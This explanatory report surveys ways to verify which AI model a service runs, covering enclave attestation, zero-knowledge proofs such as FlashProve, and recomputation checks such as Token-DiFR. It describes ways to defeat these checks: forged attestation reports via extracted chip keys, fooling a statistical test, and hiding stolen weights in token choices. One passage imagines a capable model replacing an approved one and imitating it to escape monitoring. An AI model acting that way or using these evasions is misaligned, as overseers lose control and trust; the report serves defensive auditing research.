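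This last gap seems the most serious. Trask and colleagues argue that the owner of the computer would have to collude with the chip maker to cheat. In the trial, however, Google owned both the computer and the model, and it ran the service that vouched for the enclave. AVERI had good protection against accidental leaks, which are probably how most test questions get into training data, but much less against deliberate cheating by Google. When Isaac and colleagues write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", they claim more than the trial established.

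Trask and colleagues also do not describe any check that the Gemini in the enclave was the one customers were using. *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, a British government case study of OpenMined's software, warns that a model under audit can drift from the production model. To apply the March result to the June service, the auditor would need matching hashes from the audited model and the one in service.

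The main demand was on people's time, for legal agreements and code review. That could become a burden if audits become routine. MINT Research notes that from January 2028 Illinois will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits. Lawyers are still needed when an audit uses an enclave, although standard contracts and reusable code might reduce the time needed.

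### How much slower, and how large?

Trask and colleagues, citing Nvidia, put the computing overhead of protection below 5%. Alejandro Tlaie Boria, then at the Brussels think tank Pour Demain, independently tested a bigger model, GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion weights, on eight Nvidia H200 chips. In ordinary use, protection added 5–7% to the running time.

Tlaie also tried a more thorough audit, in which a tool reads the model's internal activity as it produces an answer. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) break down the overhead in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. They work for Tinfoil, the company whose enclave service Tlaie used. The timings in seconds appear to come from a different model, with the figures for GLM-5.1 in the last column.

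| How the model ran | Unprotected | Protected | Slowdown | GLM-5.1 slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Step by step | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | not reported |
| Step by step, with the inspection tool | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

Normally the GPU records the whole sequence of operations for producing a word and replays it on a single instruction from the CPU. The inspection tool cannot work during a replay, so the CPU has to issue hundreds of separate instructions instead. Encryption slows traffic between the CPU and the GPU but hardly affects work inside the GPU, so it adds more delay when there are more instructions to send. Most of the delay, however, came from running step by step, which made even the unprotected model about 3.6 times slower. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better tool could run step by step only for the parts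 of the model under inspection.

OpenMined and Pour Demain put these measurements on the programme of a Brussels meeting in November 2026, along with a proposal for a European pilot. The panel included staff from the EU's AI Office, according to OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026).

FAR.AI writes that the weights of the largest models take up several terabytes, and that current confidential computing is typically unsuitable for running these models at scale or for large-scale training. A server with eight H200s has about 1.1 terabytes of GPU memory. A model with 3 terabytes of weights would need at least 22 of these chips, so it would take three such servers, with little memory left for users' conversations.

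When a model runs across several servers, the system has to encrypt the traffic between them and check each server's attestation, because a single unprotected machine could expose part of the weights or the questions. IBM Research's *Confidential Computing for Scaling Inference Workloads* describes the substantial administrative work and loss of performance that come with adding machines to a protected cluster. The 2024 trial's organisers warned that even when traffic is encrypted, the timing of messages between GPUs might reveal proprietary details of a model.

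Engineers have known about the gap for some time. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left the links between accelerators out of their guide. *Security for AI with Confidential Computing* (Bursell, 2025) described continuing work by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, on systems with many accelerators. Trask and colleagues still call an audit across many servers their next milestone. The 5–7% slowdown for eight chips is a poor guide to the slowdown across many servers, because the delays arise mainly where data passes between devices.

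Amean Asad of Confidential AI spoke at AViD about the problem of very large models and possible near-term workarounds, which FAR.AI's recap does not describe. Compressing the weights would let a model fit on fewer chips, but it would also change the hash and might change the model's behavior. An audit of the compressed model would therefore apply to the public service only if customers got that version too.

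### Forged reports

Everything so far assumes that the chip's signing key stays secret. Someone who extracts the key from a genuine chip can sign a report that lists any software. The developer could then run new weights in June on an unprotected machine and send the auditor a report with the March hash.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix showed they could extract such keys from current Intel and AMD processors. SecurityWeek reported that their attack, TEE.fail, needed equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack also broke the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs, which relies on the CPU's enclave. WireTap and Battering RAM, two similar attacks disclosed shortly before, worked only on machines with an older type of memory. Schneier (2025) concluded in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that none of the three manufacturers' protections could be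 trusted after a three-minute attack.

Intel and AMD published advisories but don't intend to issue mitigations, according to SC Media. This may be tolerable for an ordinary cloud customer, because the attacker needs both physical access to the machine and control of its operating system, which a remote hacker rarely has. But a developer that owns its data centre already has both. A manufacturer can revoke a key that it knows someone has stolen, but a developer cheating in secret would be very unlikely to report the theft.

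The weakness can also hurt the developer, because the auditor's side might be able to steal the weights if it had physical control of the machine. It would help if a neutral party hosted the machine. The enclosures that FAR.AI mentions, which block or record tampering, might also help.

The chip maker could also undermine the system without touching the machine, by mishandling the keys it uses to certify its chips or by making a mistake in its firmware. Trask and colleagues find the secret firmware less worrying than it might seem, because every customer gets the same firmware and an operator cannot alter it to target one victim. That is true only while the chip correctly rejects altered firmware. In February 2025, Google found a flaw in how AMD processors checked updates to their microcode, the lowest level of their instructions. The flaw let malicious microcode load despite the enclave's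 protections, according to a timeline from Unmitigated Risk. Once a manufacturer has fixed a flaw like this, the auditor can reject reports from chips with older versions, but this is not possible while the flaw is still secret.

*Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI*, by the security firm CENSUS, reports tests of the type of Google machine used in the Gemini trial. Basic attestation and isolation worked as intended, but for some firmware customers could verify the hash without being able to see the source code. Customers also had to trust services run by the vendors. A company in California may be content to trust Intel, AMD and Nvidia, but the Chinese government has reason not to, since all three are American.

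### What a genuine report leaves open

Even a genuine report with the right hash doesn't show that a model is safe, because a model that gave instructions for making a weapon could have an equally valid report. The evidence of safety has to come from the March tests.

The report also describes the software only as it was when it loaded. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model tampered with its own weights or test environment, the hash would stop matching and the system would halt. But they point out that an administrator who could log in to a badly configured enclave might change the code after the chip had signed the report. Presumably, a model that found a way to change its code could do so then too. The system would need to repeat the measurements while running to catch such changes, or else prevent them.

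Attestation can nevertheless show that certain safeguards are in place. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests requiring every use of a model to pass through access controls, safety filters and an audit log. An enclave could prove that its own software worked this way without showing users' conversations to an inspector, but this would not show how well the filters worked.

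The suggestion covers every use of a model, but an enclave can only attest to what happens inside it. A developer might attest the servers behind its public service and run an unfiltered copy of the same weights on other machines for its own staff. Customers could protect themselves by refusing answers that came without an attestation, but this would not stop the staff from using their copy or the developer from running an undeclared training run.

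## Can a cryptographic proof show which model gave an answer?

An enclave's report is only as trustworthy as the secret key in the chip. A zero-knowledge proof of inference needs no such key. The developer proves mathematically that particular weights, applied to a particular input, give a particular answer, and the proof reveals nothing else about the weights. The auditor doesn't have to trust Intel, AMD or Nvidia, because the proof's validity doesn't depend on which machine produced it. The main obstacle is computing time. In a test that Anthropic published in November 2026, making the proofs took 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary software needed to process the same text.

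*JSTprove* (2025), a paper on software for such proofs, defines the properties they need. Completeness means that an honest developer can always convince the auditor. Soundness means that a dishonest developer cannot, except with negligible probability. Zero knowledge means that the auditor learns only whether the claim is true, which keeps the developer's weights secret.

### Checking a multiplication without repeating it

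The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, which serves the same purpose as the hash in an enclave's report. Checking an ordinary hash requires hashing all the weights again, but this commitment lets the developer prove facts about individual weights later. A simple version hashes the weights in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash remains. To prove the value of one weight out of 400 billion, the developer reveals it along with 39 hashes, and the auditor uses them to recompute the final hash.

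The developer then has to show that the arithmetic was right. Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, in which it multiplies a grid of weights by a grid of numbers derived from the input. The developer writes these steps as equations over a finite field. The simplest finite fields consist of the whole numbers from 0 to *p* − 1, where *p* is a prime, and results wrap round like the hours on a clock. If *p* is 101, for example, then 60 + 50 = 9, though real systems use far larger fields.

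In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check a matrix multiplication. Suppose the weights W have rows (2, 3) and (1, 4), and the inputs X have rows (5, 1) and (2, 6). The correct product has rows (16, 20) and (13, 25), but the developer claims that the bottom row is (13, 26). The auditor picks two random numbers, say 3 and 7, and calculates:

- X times (3, 7) is (5·3 + 1·7, 2·3 + 6·7) = (22, 48).
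- W times (22, 48) is (2·22 + 3·48, 1·22 + 4·48) = (188, 214).
- The claimed product times (3, 7) is (16·3 + 20·7, 13·3 + 26·7) = (188, 221).

The last two lines should match. With *p* = 101, they wrap round to (87, 12) and (87, 19), so the auditor knows the claim is false. This particular error would have gone undetected only if the second random number had been 0, which has a 1 in 101 chance. In a large enough field, the chance is negligible.

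The auditor must choose the random numbers after the developer has committed to the product. A developer who knew the numbers would be 3 and 7 could claim a bottom row of (20, 22), which is badly wrong but passes because 20·3 + 22·7 is also 214.

For large matrices, Freivalds's check requires much less computation than the multiplication itself. Multiplying two 5,000-by-5,000 matrices in the usual way takes 125 billion multiplications, while the check takes 75 million.

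The second line of the calculation still uses the weights, which the auditor isn't supposed to see. A method called sum-check avoids this problem. Take the claim that 2·22 + 3·48 = 188. The expression 2 + *t* gives the two weights, 2 when *t* = 0 and 3 when *t* = 1. In the same way, 22 + 26*t* gives 22 and 48. The developer multiplies the two expressions and sends the product, 44 + 74*t* + 26*t*², to the auditor. The auditor checks that the product's values at *t* = 0 and *t* = 1, which are 44 and 144, add up to 188.

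Next the auditor picks a random *t*, say 5. The developer's formula gives 1,064, and the auditor calculates 22 + 26·5 = 152. The expression for the weights must therefore equal 1,064 / 152 = 7 at *t* = 5, and the developer uses the commitment to prove that it does. If the developer had claimed a total other than 188, it would have needed a different formula. Two different formulas of this kind agree at no more than two values of *t*, so a random *t* would almost always reveal the false total.

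The auditor has checked a sum involving two weights by learning one blend of them. A row of 4,096 weights takes 12 rounds, each halving the number of terms. The formula and the blend both reveal a little about the weights, so real systems add random numbers to hide them. They also replace the auditor's random choices with a hash of everything the developer has sent so far. The developer can then produce the proof alone, and anyone can check it later. Cryptographers call a short proof of this kind a zkSNARK.

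### Rounding and exponentials

Sum-check suits matrix multiplication, which consists only of additions and multiplications. A language model also rounds numbers, compares them and computes exponentials. These steps are awkward to express in a finite field, where numbers wrap around and so have no natural order.

Suppose the model has to divide 87 by 16 and drop the remainder. An honest developer writes 87 = 16·5 + 7, so the answer is 5. But with *p* = 101, a dishonest developer can write 87 = 16·6 + 92 and claim the answer is 6, because the right-hand side is 188, which wraps round to 87. To prevent this, the developer also has to prove that the remainder is less than 16, and a similar proof is needed every time the model rounds a number.

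The usual solution is a public table of inputs and their correct outputs. The developer proves that each pair of input and output appears in the table, without revealing where. This also works for exponentials, but the table can be very long: if an input can take 65,536 values, the table needs 65,536 entries. One way to shorten it is to use two tables of 256 entries and multiply the results, since e^(a+b) = e^a × e^b.

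Tables hold rounded values, so the developer proves that a slightly altered model gave the answer. *NANOZK* reports no measurable loss of accuracy in a system that uses tables for several of these steps.

### From an hour to a second

Most published tests use GPT-2, whose smallest version has 124 million weights. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025) proved an inference in less than 25 seconds, 185 and 279 times faster than two systems from the year before. They merged some equations for the non-linear steps and rearranged others so more of the work could run in parallel.

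NANOZK makes a separate proof for each of the model's layers, so different machines can work on them at once. Proving took 43 seconds for a model the size of GPT-2, and checking took 23 milliseconds. The proof was 6.9 kilobytes, though it is unclear whether this covers one layer or all of them. If proving every layer is impractical, a developer can prove only those that a statistical measure ranks as most important. This seems risky if the developer knows which layers the auditor will not check.

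At AViD, Bing-Jyue Chen presented a proof system that needs 1.5 seconds for each token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces. Chen wrote in *Speaking at AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) that the same task took 3,600 seconds three years earlier. The system handles matrix multiplication and other linear steps with a single type of equation. It also uses the structure of the tables for exponentials to make the work grow more slowly than the table. Chen reported a tenfold improvement over the previous best and said that proving had required more than 1,000 times the resources of running the model. If the improvement applies to that figure, the ratio is still above 100.

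Two weeks after AViD, *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reported even higher speeds. A model writes its reply one token at a time, and proving each step separately would repeat a lot of work. DeepProve instead proves the reply correct as a whole after it is finished. It proved 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, a more recent family of small models from Google. Spreading the work over several machines raised the speed to as much as 1,855 tokens a minute, or 31 a second, which is faster than most people read.

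| System | Model | Time to prove | Time to check | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | Under 25 s | – | Qu and colleagues |
| NANOZK | GPT-2 size | 43 s | 0.023 s | *NANOZK* |
| Chen's system | GPT-2 | 1.5 s per token | – | *Speaking at AViD Workshop 2026* |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 0.34 s per token | 1–3.7 s | Gailly and colleagues |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 0.70 s per token | 1–3.7 s | Gailly and colleagues |

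These times show the direction of progress but are a poor basis for ranking the systems. None of the four summaries specifies the hardware, and a large GPU could easily be many times faster than a CPU. The systems also prove different things. For example, Gailly and colleagues describe zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token, while DeepProve covers a whole reply. The claimed speed-ups can't be multiplied together because each team chose which earlier system to compare its own against.

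Proofs for larger models took much longer. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 preprint that reports a proving time of 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on one processor core. At that speed, proving a 400-token reply would take almost 17 hours.

### FlashProve

On November 2, Anthropic released FlashProve, the prototype it had promised. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) has eight authors. The first is Roy Rinberg, who spoke at AViD, and the others include cryptographers from MIT and EPFL, a Swiss university.

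They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights. Maverick is a "mixture of experts", so only part of it processes each token. Each mixture layer has 128 specialised parts, called experts. Each token is processed by one of these and by a shared expert that every token uses. Only about 17 billion weights are active for any one token.

The amount of computation FlashProve needs depends mostly on those 17 billion weights, which is a large part of why the test was feasible. The developer still has to prove that the model picked the right expert without saying which one, since the choice might reveal something about the weights. According to 新智元's *Anthropic亲手终结「套壳AI」！17秒扒下假模型头套，验身速度快5000倍* (2026), FlashProve does this with a hidden list that has a 1 for the chosen expert and a 0 for every other. The auditor checks a sum over all the experts, in which the zeros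 remove the experts that weren't chosen.

The weights take up 232 gigabytes, but the GPU, a single H100, has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so FlashProve keeps the weights in the computer's main memory and passes them through the GPU a section at a time. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and that the commitment can be used for about 16 million requests. The limit presumably exists because each proof reveals a few scrambled values, and the random numbers that hide the weights eventually run out.

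Each request then needs its own proof, which involves about 2,000 sum-checks. The proof's security depends on a hash function, and the designers expect it to withstand quantum computers. In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that the proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes. Checking it requires no GPU and takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one. The auditor also downloads a 6.5-megabyte commitment once.

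To check that the March and June models were the same, the auditor would need proofs of some answers from each month, all matching the same commitment. Proofs of the June answers alone would show only that the developer had committed to some model.

### What 110 tokens a second means

The most widely quoted speed for FlashProve, about 110 tokens a second, counts every token in the windows its proofs cover. According to 孙's (2026) Chinese-language summary of the technical report, *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, each proof in the main test covers a window of 1,024 tokens but checks only one token of output, the first after the prompt. FlashProve made 24 such proofs in about 223 seconds, so it established the origin of about one token every nine seconds.

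The researchers also tried checking every token of the reply. This took no measurable extra time, because the model's computation over the window is the same either way, and it brought the speed to 39.1 checked tokens a second. This figure is more useful to someone who wants to know where an answer came from, and it is impressive because DeepProve's top speed was 31 tokens a second on far smaller models.

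Much of the speed comes from handling requests in groups, which lets them share some of the work of checking the commitment.

| Requests at once | Tokens per second | Time for the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 58 s |
| 24 | 110 | 223 s |
| 64 | 123 | about 530 s |

The time for 64 requests is calculated from the speed. Razzaq notes that groups of this size are unreliable on a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory.

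The only earlier proof of an inference by Maverick came from VerInf, another open-source system. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that it took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. On raw speed, FlashProve is about 5,700 times faster, close to the 5,500 that 新智元 reports. However, VerInf proved one request by itself, which takes FlashProve 58 seconds, or just under 900 times faster. VerInf also ran on a DGX Spark, a desktop computer whose memory is less than a tenth as fast as an H100's, so a like-for-like figure would be well below 900.

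The comparison of checking times seems fairer, because both systems used ordinary processors. VerInf needed 17.7 hours on 20 cores to check a 93.6-gigabyte proof. An auditor could hardly do that routinely, but could manage the other system's 17 seconds and 19 megabytes.

### Compared with running the model

To measure FlashProve's overhead, the researchers ran Maverick on eight H100s with vLLM, a popular program for serving models. FlashProve used about 72 times as much GPU time per request as vLLM did, and about 94 times as much at the highest load they tested.

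孙 explains that the vLLM figure covers only prefill, the stage in which a model reads its input. Writing a reply takes much more GPU time per token than reading, because the model has to finish each token before starting the next. The overhead for a whole request with a long reply would therefore be lower than 72. But large developers probably run their models more efficiently than a standard copy of vLLM, which would make their ratio higher. I would treat 72 to 94 as a reasonable guide to the order of magnitude.

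If a developer proved 1% of its requests, the proofs would add 72 to 94% to the GPU time. Proving 0.1% would add 7 to 9%, slightly more than the 5 to 7% that enclaves added in the tests on eight chips. The enclaves' overhead covers every answer, but a proof doesn't depend on a secret that the developer might steal.

For a service that handles 100 million requests a day, each of 1,024 tokens, proving 1% of them at FlashProve's speed would keep about 108 H100s busy around the clock. The proofs would total roughly 19 terabytes a day, and checking them all would occupy about 240 processor threads. A large AI company could afford this for a model like Maverick, but it would cost far more for the largest models.

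FlashProve suits spot checks because the user gets the answer immediately and separate hardware makes the proof later, by repeating the computation from a full record. The developer must not know in advance which answers it will have to prove. The number of answers the auditor should pick depends on how often the developer might cheat.

The delay matters more when the threat is an intruder. 孙 notes that a user might act on a malicious answer before anyone discovers the tampering, and that a later proof cannot undo a leak of secrets through a reply.

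### Could every answer come with a proof?

FlashProve supports the optimism in *AViD Workshop 2026* about proving which model is running, at least for occasional checks on short requests. Proving every answer of a frontier model in real time is much harder. Based on the published figures, each GPU running prefill would need another 72 to 94 GPUs to produce the proofs, and proving even one short request would take about a minute.

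Proving has quickly become more efficient. Chen's figures for GPT-2 imply a 2,400-fold improvement in three years, or about 13-fold a year. If FlashProve improved at the same rate, its overhead would drop from 94 to about 7 within a year. That may be too hopeful, because the early systems had a lot of inefficiencies that were easy to fix, and some of the gain probably came from better hardware. Some overhead will also remain as long as the prover has to repeat the model's computation.

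FlashProve is also limited to 1,024 tokens, including the prompt, which is less than two pages of English. An AI agent working on a large program may read hundreds of thousands of tokens. A standard model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text 100 times longer needs about 10,000 times as many comparisons. The start-up Attestable, which announced $20 million in funding in August 2026, says its system handles 16,000 tokens on one H100. According to noze, Attestable said people had thought practical proofs of this kind were impossible.

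### What the proof leaves out

FlashProve proves the output of an integer version of Maverick, which the researchers made from public weights that someone else had already compressed to 4 bits. Commercial services normally use floating-point numbers, which round differently. When two tokens have almost equal scores, the served model and the proved one could choose different tokens, and a genuine answer would then fail the check. The developer could avoid this by serving the integer version. 孙 lists this difference in arithmetic as one of the system's limits.

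The main test also checks whether a token had the highest score, but many services pick partly at random among the most likely tokens. A proof for those services would have to include the random choice.

The auditor needs the input as well as the answer. The input includes the system prompt, so the developer would have to disclose the prompt or find a way to prove that it hadn't changed. FlashProve also doesn't hide the model's architecture, which some developers treat as confidential.

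FlashProve itself could also contain a mistake. According to 新智元, Claude wrote almost all of it, including the 114-page specification, and no person could realistically check every line. The team therefore had Claude write proofs of completeness, soundness and zero knowledge in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. These proofs fill 398 megabytes, about 95% of the published code. People worked with Claude on the six definitions at the top, which state what "secure" means.

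The repository contains two programs for checking FlashProve's proofs. One is written in Lean and is slow, but it is guaranteed to accept only what the soundness theorem covers. The other is a faster C++ version for everyday use, and the two agreed on every test. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the working code all match. The program that makes the proofs has no formal guarantee. An auditor can tolerate that, since a sound checker rejects bad proofs, but a developer might worry that a bug would leak its model's weights.

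### Uses beyond an audit

Anthropic suggests that a software company could prove it had used a particular model to look for security flaws. The company might show, for instance, that the model had spent at least a million tokens on new code without finding a flaw. At 110 tokens a second, the proofs would take about two and a half hours on one H100. But the model would have to work in nearly a thousand separate windows, each too short for most serious programs, so the result would be weak evidence that the code was safe.

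In another of Anthropic's scenarios, an AI system does the cheating. A more capable model might replace an approved one and imitate it to escape the stricter monitoring it would otherwise face. A proof tied to the approved weights would expose the switch, unless the model had also gained control of the checking.

Anthropic connects this work to its call for slower development because regulators could use the proofs to confirm that a company's chips were serving approved models. But like attestation, the proofs can't rule out undeclared training.

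For now these uses are hypothetical. Anthropic describes FlashProve as "intermediate progress". Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* that there are no plans to deploy it at Anthropic or any other lab.

### A cheaper and weaker check

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster method that gives somewhat less certainty. The developer commits to a record of the model's intermediate calculations, then reveals only a few entries along random paths from the output back to the input. A proof takes milliseconds instead of minutes, but is somewhat larger.

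The method relies on different models leaving clearly different records. Tests on Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion weights, and on a small image classifier supported this. Several attempts to fake a record also failed. These results are weaker evidence than a soundness proof, which also covers attacks nobody has thought of. They may be enough for an auditor who can ask many times and a developer who would face a heavy penalty if caught.

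Anchuri and colleagues also describe a protocol for two competing servers that run the same model. If their answers differ, the servers compare their records at the halfway point, then at the middle of whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. With a million steps, about 20 comparisons are enough to find the first disagreement, and the auditor only has to work out which server is right about that step. The protocol needs just one honest server, but both must have the weights. A developer may be reluctant to give a competitor a copy.

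## Can an auditor check answers by running the model again?

An auditor can also check an answer by having a trusted machine run the model again, which is called recomputation. To find out whether the June service uses the March model, the auditor has the machine load the March weights, rerun a sample of June requests and compare the results with the answers users received.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, describe a system with three steps:

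1. The server that passes messages between users and the model logs every input and output, together with the versions of the model and software and the random seed. The seed is the number from which the software generates all its random choices, so the same seed leads to the same choices.
2. A separate, isolated server picks logged answers at random and reruns them with trusted copies of the model and software.
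3. The security team investigates any difference that is too large to be innocent.

Checking an answer by rerunning the model takes less compute than generating it, because the checking server already has the whole answer and can process every position in a single pass. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that this lets the server process 3 to 10 times as many tokens per second. Recomputation therefore takes far less compute than a FlashProve proof.

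The disadvantage is that the checking machine needs the model's weights. A company looking for intruders on its own servers already has the weights, and so does anyone checking a service that runs an open model. An outside auditor of a secret model would need a machine that both the auditor and the developer trust, perhaps inside the developer's data centre.

### Why the same question gets different answers

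Even with the right weights and seed, the two answers often differ slightly, because computers round numbers and the result depends on the order of the additions. A standard 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits. Around 100 million, it can only be a multiple of 8. Adding the same three numbers in two different orders gives:

- (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1
- 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 = 0

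In the second line, −100,000,000 + 1 should be −99,999,999, but the computer rounds it back to −100,000,000 and the 1 disappears.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the American AI company Thinking Machines, shows that a language model's answers to the same prompt usually vary because of batching. A server handles several users' requests together, and the GPU's software splits up the long sums behind each token differently depending on how many requests there are. This can slightly change the totals, so one user's answer depends on how busy the server is. Another popular explanation is that a GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable order, but the paper shows that this is rarely the cause, since a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication gets exactly the same result.

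Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times. They had switched off random word choice, so every answer should have been the same, but they got 80 different ones. The most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Rounding had changed which of two closely scored tokens the model chose, and each later token depended on the ones before it.

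In mixture-of-experts models, rounding can also change which expert processes a token. Some systems limit how many tokens an expert can take at once, so one user's request can push another user's token to a different expert.

The result can also depend on the type of chip. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, a sum of four products whose correct value is 0.002. Nvidia's A100 computes 0.0020, but its L40S computes 0.

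An auditor who insisted on identical answers would therefore accuse many honest developers. Researchers have tried to solve this either by accepting small differences or by reproducing the rounding exactly.

### Accepting small differences

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a test, Token-DiFR, that measures how far each token in the log is from the one the auditor's rerun would have chosen. At each step the model gives every possible token a score, or logit. Serving software such as vLLM then adds a random number to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. The auditor knows the seed and can therefore generate the same random numbers.

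Suppose the auditor's machine gets these invented totals for the next token:

| Token | Logit | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queens | 6.10 | 0.42 | 6.52 |
| New | 5.20 | 1.30 | 6.50 |
| Boston | 3.00 | 0.50 | 3.50 |

The auditor would choose "Queens". If the log also has "Queens", the token scores 0. If it has "New", the score is 6.52 − 6.50 = 0.02, which rounding could easily explain. "Boston" would score 3.02, which is too large to be a rounding difference. The auditor caps very high scores so that one odd token doesn't dominate, averages them over many tokens, and compares the average with those from honest runs. The checking machine always continues from the token in the log, so an early difference doesn't carry over into later comparisons.

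Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights. When the developer was honest, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. They then tried several kinds of cheating and error, including compressing the weights from 16 bits each to 4. A developer might do this secretly because the compressed model needs about a quarter of the memory. Token-DiFR detected this compression within 300 tokens, with an AUC above 0.999. AUC measures how well a test separates two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Detecting compression of only the model's working memory typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

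Using the seed makes the check harder to fool. A simpler test ignores the seed and measures how unlikely the genuine model would be to produce the answers. Karvonen and colleagues fooled that test by adjusting how randomly the compressed model chose its words, but Token-DiFR, which uses the seed, still caught the compression.

The test is weaker when the auditor has to allow for many kinds of honest set-up. With the largest model, pooling results from two types of GPU made it hard to notice a small change in the randomness setting, although another way of combining the scores solved this. A second software package running the genuine model produced differences about as large as those from compressing the working memory. Karvonen and colleagues had a sensible reason for leaving this package out of their main analysis, but the choice shows that someone has to decide which differences count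 as honest. A developer will want a generous limit on these differences, which also makes cheating easier.

A companion test, Activation-DiFR, compares the model's internal numbers and needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit compression. The developer has to save a small fingerprint of those numbers as the model runs. An earlier system, *TOPLOC*, stores 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and Activation-DiFR needs 25–75% less data than existing methods. But these fingerprints don't show where the text came from. A developer could take an answer from anywhere, run it through the right model and save a valid fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend using both tests where the stakes are high.

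They did not test speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check. An auditor of a commercial service would probably have to account for it.

Companies have their own reasons to run such tests. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers. A routine comparison with a trusted copy might have caught it much sooner.

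### Could someone smuggle out the weights?

If the auditor accepts small differences, whoever controls the server can sometimes choose between acceptable tokens, and could use those choices to hide information in ordinary-looking answers. Rinberg and colleagues worked out how quickly an intruder could steal a model's weights this way without being caught.

The tests covered two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion weights, and two Qwen mixture-of-experts models, with 7 and 30 billion, using 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest model, the check cut the information that could leak unnoticed to less than 0.5% of what the answers could otherwise carry, which would slow the thief by a factor of at least 200. Stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of one, and by then the model might be out of date. The real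 slowdown could be greater, because the calculation assumes the thief exploits every acceptable choice perfectly.

The paper gives two different false-positive rates for this result. The abstract gives a limit of 10⁻², or 1%, while the list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. If the rate is per token, a million honest tokens would produce up to 10,000 false alarms in the first case and 100 in the second. A security team could investigate 100, but it would need to automate almost all of the work to handle 10,000.

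The result also depends on a complete log that nobody can alter, a checking server that the intruder hasn't reached, and a sample that the intruder can't predict. The check covers only theft through the model's answers, so it wouldn't stop someone from stealing a disk.

At AViD, Rinberg presented a prototype that overcame the problem of inconsistent answers, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, which doesn't specify how. The prototype may have accepted small differences, as Rinberg's two papers from 2025 do. Or it may have worked like FlashProve, which Rinberg also worked on and which avoids the problem by using whole numbers, because they give the same total in any order.

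### Reproducing the rounding

The other solution removes the freedom altogether, so that a single wrong bit counts as a failure. The developer can do this with software that always adds in the same order, however many requests are in the batch. When Thinking Machines did this, all 1,000 answers about Feynman came out the same. But the software was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some improvements.

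Others have since worked on the speed and reliability of this approach:

- *LLM-42* (2026) lets the model write at full speed, then repeats the calculation in a fixed order before releasing the text. If a token doesn't match, the system goes back and continues from there.
- *Vosti* (2026) comes with machine-checked proofs that batch size and scheduling cannot change the order of operations, as long as the model and set-up stay the same.
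- *Detent* (2026) describes order-preserving software that runs at close to normal speed.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek also reports very little slowdown from such software in its V4 models. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a commercial service that settles disputes about an answer by running the model again and checking for an exact match. Researchers at New York University and the company Gensyn AI won the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy's *Best Poster Award* (2026) for work on operations that give the same bits every time.

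If a developer doesn't want to change its software, the auditor can instead imitate the developer's rounding. Nvidia doesn't publish exactly how its chips add numbers, so Badash and colleagues worked it out by running carefully chosen sums. In one test, they made some inputs huge, with values that cancelled out, and the rest tiny. If the total still included the tiny values, the chip must have added the huge ones separately first. By trying every possible group, they reconstructed the order of addition. Other tests showed how the chip rounds and how much precision it keeps along the way.

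The resulting program, Hawkeye, reproduces a GPU's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. It matched every result in tests on three generations of Nvidia chips (Ampere, Hopper and Ada Lovelace) and three number formats, including multiplications of 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. The auditor only needs to know which GPU the developer used. But a language model does more than multiply matrices, and the software also affects the order in which the pieces are added.

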